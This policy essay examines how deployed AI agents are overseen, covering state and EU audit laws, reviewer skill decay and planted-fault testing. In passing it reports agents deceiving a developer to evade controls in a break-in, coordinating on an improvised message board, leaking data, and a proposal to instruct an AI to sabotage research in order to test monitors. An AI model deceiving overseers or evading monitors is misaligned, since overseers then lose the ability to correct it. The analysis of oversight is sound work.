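Critics say that the fees have made the FDA dependent on the industry. Congress must renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance targets with the companies that pay. If the fees lapsed, the FDA would lose much of its drug-review budget, which weakens its position in those talks. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed their data. The criticism is a fair warning, but the study can't show that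 the fees themselves made reviewers lenient, because a deadline could have the same effect whoever was paying.

The limits on how the FDA could spend the money are more relevant to agents. For the first ten years, it could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs before approval, not on looking for harm once patients were taking them. Companies had agreed to pay for faster decisions. AI developers could have similar reasons to support a fee that gets new models approved sooner, but much less reason to support one that pays people to review what their agents do after approval.

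The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to pay the state's emergency management agency a pro rata share of the estimated cost of administering the law, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The agency is better protected than the FDA because it makes the estimate itself and doesn't have to negotiate targets with the developers. But the fee pays for work such as handling disclosures and incident reports, while Illinois relies on auditors hired by the developers for examinations.

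### The Illinois audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, which the earlier laws in California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes for the bill of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met this and related duties.

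The rules on auditors are fairly strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes. The report must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

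The larger limitation is that the audit concerns catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The 208 failures a year in the example are separate incidents costing $1 million each, so none comes near the threshold. If a faulty update caused one failure at each of the 1,000 firms, the total would be exactly $1 billion, and the Act requires more than that. A leaked home address would not count toward the $1 billion because it is not property damage.

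One part of the definition covers cyberattacks, and acts that would be theft or extortion if a person had committed them, when a model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". As customers review less, more of their agents' conduct will meet that condition, but the damage must still be enormous for the definition to apply.

The Act's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had clearly raised the risk of catastrophe, and it had not happened in a test designed to provoke it.

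An Illinois audit could still cover ordinary work indirectly, because a developer must follow its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework that people would investigate a stated share of the alerts from customers' agents, the auditor would have to check whether they did. If the developer later weakened the promise, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders would then be told about cuts, which a voluntary promise doesn't ensure. But the Act doesn't require developers to make this promise, and a developer that expects an audit has a reason to promise less.

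The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit duty applies, and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer could save money by skipping a $1.5 million audit and paying the first fine, though the publicity might cost it more. Under the Act, Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

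### California and New York

California has begun by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. The state must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation", which is closer to examining deployed agents than anything in the Illinois audit. However, under the law, nobody has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's author,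 Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary.

Developers and customers both have a legal reason to volunteer for audits. If somebody sues them over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A firm in the running example expects to pay $10,400 a year for harm its agent does, and its share of the audits costs $1,500. The audits would be worth buying if they reduced what courts made the firm pay by more than about 14%. But the incentive is weak for harm that victims can't trace.

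AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts state-mandated audits to register. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and the public will be able to use it to report misconduct by auditors. Auditors will pay an annual fee, which they will probably pass on to the companies they audit.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The legislature weakened this safeguard, and the signed law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later therefore has a reason to be lenient, although the law also bans interests that would impair independence in general terms.

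New York, by contrast, dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* still listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that this version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's 2025 law on frontier developers. It also uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must say how far outside evaluators helped assess those risks, but they don't have to hire any.

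The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The office could require more detailed disclosures from developers, but it would be harder to use that power to restore a duty the legislature had just removed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

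The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its external auditors would check whether a company's controls work, which might include its monitoring of customers' agents, but none of those three commitments requires anyone to read a sample of what the agents did. The companies pay, and can stop when they like. A signatory that stopped would risk an argument with the White House, which may deter it more than a $1 million fine would, but only while the president cares about the accord.

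### European duties on sellers and customers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to ordering somebody to watch agents at work. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, deciding whether a person can get credit, marking exams and running critical infrastructure. They fall on both the company that sells the system, which the Act calls the provider, and the customer:

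- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its results and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the customer to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The customer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and generally keep its logs for at least six months.
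- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including after the sale.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Once they apply, somebody will have to look at the routine work of high-risk agents, but how closely is much less certain. The Act doesn't generally require a person to check each result, and it sets no sample size or minimum detection rate. Customers monitor according to the provider's instructions, so the amount of checking depends largely on what the provider asks for, and a provider competing for customers has a reason to ask for little. Article 72 may be more valuable because the provider can see failures across many customers,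 if those customers share what they find.

The Act classifies systems by their use, so an agent can be high-risk in a bank's lending department but not in the team that runs its website. A tool like Bashi AI's, which drafts loan memos, would probably be high-risk if a European lender used it to judge a person's creditworthiness. It would not be high-risk if used for loans to companies. Its seller might argue that it is exempt because a memo only helps prepare for a person's decision. The Act allows that exemption in some cases, but not if the system builds profiles of individuals. The coding agent that leaks visitors' addresses would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

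The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Like the American state laws, these duties mainly concern the developer's practices and the most dangerous things a model can do.

| Measure | Who has to act | When | Would anyone have to examine an ordinary agent's routine work? |
|---|---|---|---|
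| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Audits from January 2028 | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| California SB 813 | The state, and organisations that want official status | Criteria due by January 2028 | No, but a developer or customer can choose to pay for it |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Register due by January 2029 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | January 2027 | No |
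| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Signed in September 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and customers | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk uses only, and to an uncertain depth |

Customers can therefore stop reviewing most coding agents without breaking any of these laws, and in most cases nobody else has to start.

### Objections to compulsory review

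Cost is the obvious objection to making customers review everything. In the running example, human checks on every task would cost $104 million a year, while a monitor, people to answer its alerts and regular audits might prevent as much harm for $16 million. Passi and Singh also note that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. The objection is sound against a rule that a human must approve everything, but much weaker against a rule that requires sampling or monitoring.

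A second objection is that people will approve the work without looking at it. With an average loss of $10 a task, a $5 check is worth its cost to society only if it catches more than half of the failures. If reviewers did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, $104 million of compulsory checks would prevent only about $28 million of harm.

Empty approval can also do damage. Passi and Singh warn that the person in charge may become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had no means to prevent. A company could then point to the approval as proof that it acted responsibly. Passi and Singh add that people grow complacent about reliable agents, so the problem should get worse as agents improve.

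Passi and Singh propose putting duties on organisations as well as on the person who clicks "approve". They say customers should give overseers enough time, training and authority, keep records of incidents and allow independent reviews. The EU has written part of this into Article 26. A regulator could go further and require evidence that review works, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. A firm whose reviewers missed most of the faults would have to improve or replace its checks. This requirement would be harder to meet with a signature alone, though firms might plant faults that are too easy to find.

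Compulsory audits may also protect large developers from competition, because an audit of a given size costs the same however many customers the agent has. In the running example, six audits a year would cost a developer with 1,000 customers about 7 cents a task, but would cost a rival with 100 customers 72 cents a task.

Illinois deals with this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the audits. That keeps small firms in business, but their agents can hurt people too. The audit duty also does not cover a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model, unless the company itself trains models on the required scale. A levy on every task could avoid the problem by paying for all the audits from one fund. Small developers would pay the same rate per task as large ones, and large developers would in effect subsidise their rivals' audits. Large developers would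 probably object, and the state would have to decide how many audits to fund for a very small developer.

Some critics think lawmakers are acting before anyone knows how to audit AI well. At a July 2025 hearing on AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce called registering AI auditors premature without auditing standards, according to a machine-written summary in Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature quoted another warning, that having to coordinate responsibilities could make the scheme more expensive. Brundage and colleagues support audits but worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to be free to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected, and to repeat their work after a major release or a serious incident.

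Waiting for perfect standards would also have a drawback, since auditors improve their methods partly by doing audits. California's working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, may help. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the state's two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. But the first compulsory audits in Illinois can begin a year before California has to open its register, and developers will choose from the few organisations that already know how to do them.

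## Keeping reviewers and auditors ready

Money and legal duties produce oversight only if people can still do the work. Oversight capacity, the ability to examine agents closely, depends on several things that decline at different speeds. A firm that tracks only its number of reviewers may not notice that they are out of practice, or that nobody kept the logs they need.

| Part of oversight capacity | What wears it away | How to measure it |
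|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Lack of practice | Tell reviewers that a set of work contains faults, and see how many they find without AI help |
| Attention | Long sessions in which faults are rare | Plant faults in routine work without warning, and see how many reviewers catch |
| Knowledge of the firm's own systems | Departures, and changes that nobody reads | Ask the people responsible to explain a recent change |
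| Staff numbers | Resignations and hiring freezes | Count the people who have reviewed recently and could start tomorrow |
| Records and access | Deleted logs and lapsed agreements | Pick a task from six months ago and try to reconstruct what the agent did |
| Budget | A single annual decision | Count the months of funding already committed |

A firm can tell lost skill from lost attention by testing the same reviewers with and without warning. Suppose they find 80% of faults when told to look for them, but only 30% when the faults appear in routine work. They still have the skill, so shorter sessions would probably help more than training.

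These tests need many planted faults. If reviewers catch 60% of 50 faults, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which could hide a serious decline. With 200 faults, it is about 7 points.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs that cost less to monitor. Reviewers may take less time while approving just as much, spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use this data for surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people know it is used to judge them.

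### Rare faults and lost attention

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more a machine can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what the machine is doing, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Later experiments support the loss of attention her argument predicts more firmly than the loss of skill.

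Many of those experiments ask people to find a target in a cluttered picture, such as a letter T among Ls or a knife in an X-rayed bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in their artificial baggage-screening task, people missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

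This seems to be lost attention, because the people tested know what the target looks like. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. The fall in detection among Anthropic's paid testers during long sessions probably has a similar cause, since nobody forgets within one session what a dangerous command looks like.

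The effect of rarity in real jobs is less clear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but difficult images and clever concealment could explain some of those misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity in a medical search task, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

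All of these experiments used pictures, so applying them to agents' work takes some guesswork. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image stays in view until the screener moves on, whereas older vigilance experiments used signals that soon vanished. Reading an agent's finished work is more like screening, and watching the agent live is more like the vigilance experiments. Dangerous failures may also be far rarer than the targets in either kind of task, and in the running example they occur once in 100,000 tasks.

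People can also miss a problem because they trust the machine to find it. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed. They made errors around 55% of the time, even with the information they needed in front of them. The pilots failed at cross-checking rather than at flying, though the article doesn't describe the studies' methods.

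Inattentive reviewers could even make later agents worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, tired reviewers may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They describe this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that detects possible growths during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before this change with 648 from the three months after it, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations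 before the change and 22.4% after it, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, gives several reasons for caution. The later patients included fewer women and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but other differences probably remain. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London likewise warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found no other direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

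A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
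|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary effect, closer to lost attention than to lost skill, that fades once people work without AI again. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspects over-reliance on AI explains part of the decline.

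The Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase. A reviewer who checks an agent's work by hand but uses AI for everything else is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Programmers who learn with AI may never acquire the skill to review code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and didn't make them significantly faster on average. This matters to any firm that will have to replace its reviewers with people who learned to program alongside an agent. The experiments don't show that experienced programmers forget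 what they know, because they only concern learning.

Staff may lose their knowledge of a firm's systems faster than their general skill. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such developers may be able to read the code, but they don't know what is in it.

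### How long a neglected team lasts

Suppose a team of 100 reviewers serves all 1,000 firms in the running example. If 20% leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 51 remain after three years (100 × 0.8³).

Now suppose that a model update raises the rate of dangerous failures from 1 in 100,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each check, for 30 hours a week, makes 360 checks a week. With N reviewers and a detection rate of d, the average number of weeks until the team catches a first failure is

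10,000 / (d × N × 360)

The table converts this to days, and also shows what happens if lack of practice cuts the detection rate from 60% to 45%:

| Years without hiring | Reviewers left | Days to first catch at 60% detection | Days to first catch at 45% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 64 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 51 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

Judging by headcount, the team would seem to have lost about half its capacity. If its detection rate has also fallen, it takes more than two and a half times as long to notice the problem. The update causes about 36 more failures a week across the 1,000 firms, so the delay of just over five days would cost about $27 million.

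A developer can release an update to every customer overnight, but rebuilding a team takes months. Bodkin and colleagues propose two months as a reasonable limit for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. If hiring adds three months, a team that meets this proposed limit could still need five months to have replacements ready.

The Hugging Face attack gives an idea of how much warning there might be. OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board about 46 days before the break-in. A firm that started hiring reviewers at a sign like that would have them more than three months too late. A firm has lost review capacity too early if rebuilding it would take longer than the warning lasts.

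A firm can gain time by going back to the previous model or switching the agent off. But the developer may have withdrawn the old model, and the firm may no longer have people who can do the agent's work by hand. Nobody will accept the disruption of either step until someone has recognised the danger.

A small firm can lose all its review capacity when one person leaves. In the example, each firm gives its agent 400 tasks a week, and one reviewer could check nearly all of them. If a firm's only reviewer has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the firm has about a 49% chance of losing that person within three years.

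### Planted faults

Airports train and test baggage screeners with planted threats, much as sentinel auditing uses planted errors. Their threat image projection systems insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require these systems and also use them to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

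Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that screeners who spot a planted image immediately learn that it was artificial. Those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. Screeners who meet the standard also need regular computer-based training to keep up their detection rate, according to studies cited in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

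Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of them. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays, most with a planted T, and gave feedback after each. They still raised very few false alarms.

The benefit was narrow, however. In a later experiment, 81 people looked for either a T or an O, and one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. People found 78.9% of the real targets with that letter, up from 70.5% without planting. For the other letter, the rate rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A firm that plants only leaked passwords may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting those but not other faults. It should vary the faults and base some of them on incidents at other firms.

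Planting targets may also just make people more likely to raise an alarm. Chen and Howe compared it with the Australian practice of having two people read each breast scan. They gave each picture to one reader and used the time saved to show that reader many planted targets. In an experiment with simulated tumours, readers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and were about as good as before at telling pictures with a target from those without. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Each of their experiments had only 34 participants, none of them radiologists.

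More false alarms may still be worth accepting when a miss is very expensive. In the running example, raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points prevents an average of $1 of harm per check. If investigating a false alarm costs $50, society gains as long as false alarms rise by less than 2 percentage points. A customer who bears 5% of the harm gains only 5 cents per check, and would reject the change if false alarms rose by more than 0.1 percentage points.

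Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies for rare-target misses, including pairs of searchers and forced delays, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst fades over a few dozen pictures, so a firm should spread planted faults through the year instead of saving them for an annual test. It could show reviewers altered copies of finished work, so that no planted fault reaches a live system. The copies must look real, which is already a problem with some of the planted images used in airports.

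### Practice, rotation and drills

Planted faults work only if reviewers still do routine checks among which the faults can be hidden. A firm can therefore have reviewers keep checking a minimum sample of the agents' tasks for practice, even when the checks no longer pay for themselves. If 100 reviewers each made 40 checks a week, which would take each of them just over three hours, the sample would cost about $1 million a year, or 5 cents for each task the agents do. The reviewers could do other work for the rest of the week.

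At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a year of these checks would include only about two dangerous failures. The sample would keep reviewers familiar with ordinary work and everyday errors, but they would need planted faults to practise spotting dangerous failures. If four of each reviewer's 40 weekly checks contained a planted fault, the team would handle about 20,000 planted faults a year, more than enough to measure its detection rate every month.

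Reviewers also need to do the underlying work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The World Economic Forum compares this with requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. If reviewers worked unaided one day in ten and got half as much done on those days, the firm would lose 5% of their output. That loss is modest, but it recurs every year, and a manager with a deadline will be tempted to skip the practice. It is also unclear how much practice agent reviewers would need.

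A drill tests parts of a team's readiness that individual practice can't. The organiser might announce that last night's update has made an agent dangerous, then time how long staff take to get the logs, start checking and find someone with the authority to stop the agent. A drill might have revealed beforehand that OpenAI's responders didn't know how to judge the alert they received in June. A day-long drill for ten people every quarter would take 40 working days of staff time a year.

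Developers can run a harsher test. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation tells an AI system to sabotage its research, then checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. The proposal focuses on automated safeguards, but a firm could also measure how people respond to the alerts.

### Logs and a shared team

Even if reviewers relearn lost skills, they can't examine deleted logs. How long firms should keep logs depends on how long harm takes to surface. Europe's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would have covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI identified within 54 days. It would be too short for a loan memo whose error is discovered when the borrower defaults three years later. Firms also need money to search their logs, as OpenAI's costly search of its own records shows.

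Small firms could share a standing team. A full-time team of 100 would cost about $8.6 million a year at $5 a check, or $8,600 for each of the 1,000 firms. The people who investigate alerts in the running example could form most of that team at no further cost, since 2.08 million alerts a year would keep about 120 people busy. But if firms cut those people to save money, they would also lose their emergency capacity. Reviewers who see only alerts get no practice with harm that the monitor misses, so they should also review some tasks it has passed.

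An outside team won't know how each firm's systems work, so each firm would need at least one person who does. The firm should also agree in advance which records the team can open. The team could then start work on the day of an emergency instead of waiting for lawyers to settle the terms.

### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to test whether AI developers' staff understand the research they direct. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes and where they may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

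At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code and the reasons for major decisions. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, beyond what experts generally know. The auditor gives one of three grades:

- A pass means that the group's understanding was acceptable when it approved the work.
- A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area.
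- A failure pauses every release that depends on the work until the group shows that it understands it.

A department that fails repeatedly could lose its right to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals should face no penalty, partly so they have less reason to bluff. Staff could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal.

A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90. Suppose each audit takes 40 hours of staff time, mostly for the auditors' preparation. Seventeen audits every three months would then take 680 hours, or a little more than one person's full-time work. The delay when a team fails is a bigger burden than the staff time, and the pressure to pass people will be greatest just before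 a big release.

Nobody has tried these audits at a leading developer, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. Auditors would also need expertise similar to that of the people they examine, and few people have it. The proposal covers AI research, not customers' use of agents, though a customer could adopt a simpler version. For example, a bank might ask the person responsible for a lending agent to explain three of last month's decisions without AI help.

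Staff are likely to read the agent's work more carefully if they know that someone may question them about it next week, regardless of the grades they get. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

### If monitors keep pace with agents

All of these remedies cost money, and some people think human capacity for oversight is becoming less important. If monitors improve as fast as the agents they watch, a firm could lay off its reviewers and spend the money on better software. Anthropic's experiment partly supports this view because its classifier caught far more of the planted commands than people did. People may also get better at working with agents, as they did with search engines.

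Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as it carries out a long plan. They also doubt that training agents on users' preferences will remove the need for oversight, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. Bodkin and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't treat AI checks as a substitute for human understanding until someone proves that the checks are adequate.

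Demanding proof sets the bar too high, since human review couldn't meet it either. More modest evidence could justify a smaller team:

- Over several generations of agents, the monitor's miss rate on planted faults stays level or falls, including on faults that its developer has never seen.
- The monitor also catches harm that looks like ordinary work, such as the leaked address, as well as conspicuous actions like deleting a database.
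- Skilled people who check a large random sample of tasks that the monitor passed find almost nothing it should have stopped.
- A monitor built on a different developer's model finds few failures that the first one missed.

The evidence on monitors is mixed so far. Anthropic's classifier improved after outside testing, but OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Gathering better evidence also takes people who can recognise a failure the monitor has missed. Good monitors could therefore justify a smaller team, but it would still need enough people to run such tests and provide a first response in an emergency.

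### When to bring review back

A firm should decide in advance what will restart review, because after a long quiet period any single warning is easy to explain away. These events should each trigger a response:

- **A new model or a major update.** At 400 tasks a week, full review would take about three working days to complete the 239 checks in the earlier example. If those checks turned up no errors, everyday errors would probably still be too rare for routine review to pay. The firm would still need a shared audit to learn about rare, dangerous failures.
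- **A new use, tool or permission.** An agent's record of writing documentation reveals little about how it will handle payments, so review should start again for the new work.
- **An incident.** This includes incidents at other firms that use the same model. The firm should search its own logs for similar behaviour as well as checking new work.
- **Missed planted faults.** The reviewer may need a break, different work or retraining. If a whole team's detection rate falls below the level the firm has set, someone else should recheck a sample of what the team recently approved.
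- **More errors in the practice sample.** The agent may have changed without an announcement, or customers may have started giving it harder tasks.
- **A change to the monitor, or an outage.** Planted faults can show whether the new version still catches what the old one did. During an outage, people should approve risky actions or the agent should stop taking them.
- **The departure of the last person who understands a system.** The agent should make no major changes to that system until somebody else can explain it.

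Each trigger needs a named person who can order the review without first having to justify its cost, and a specified result that must be reached before the review can end. If the firm no longer has enough people to do the review, that person must also be able to limit what the agent does until the firm has enough again.
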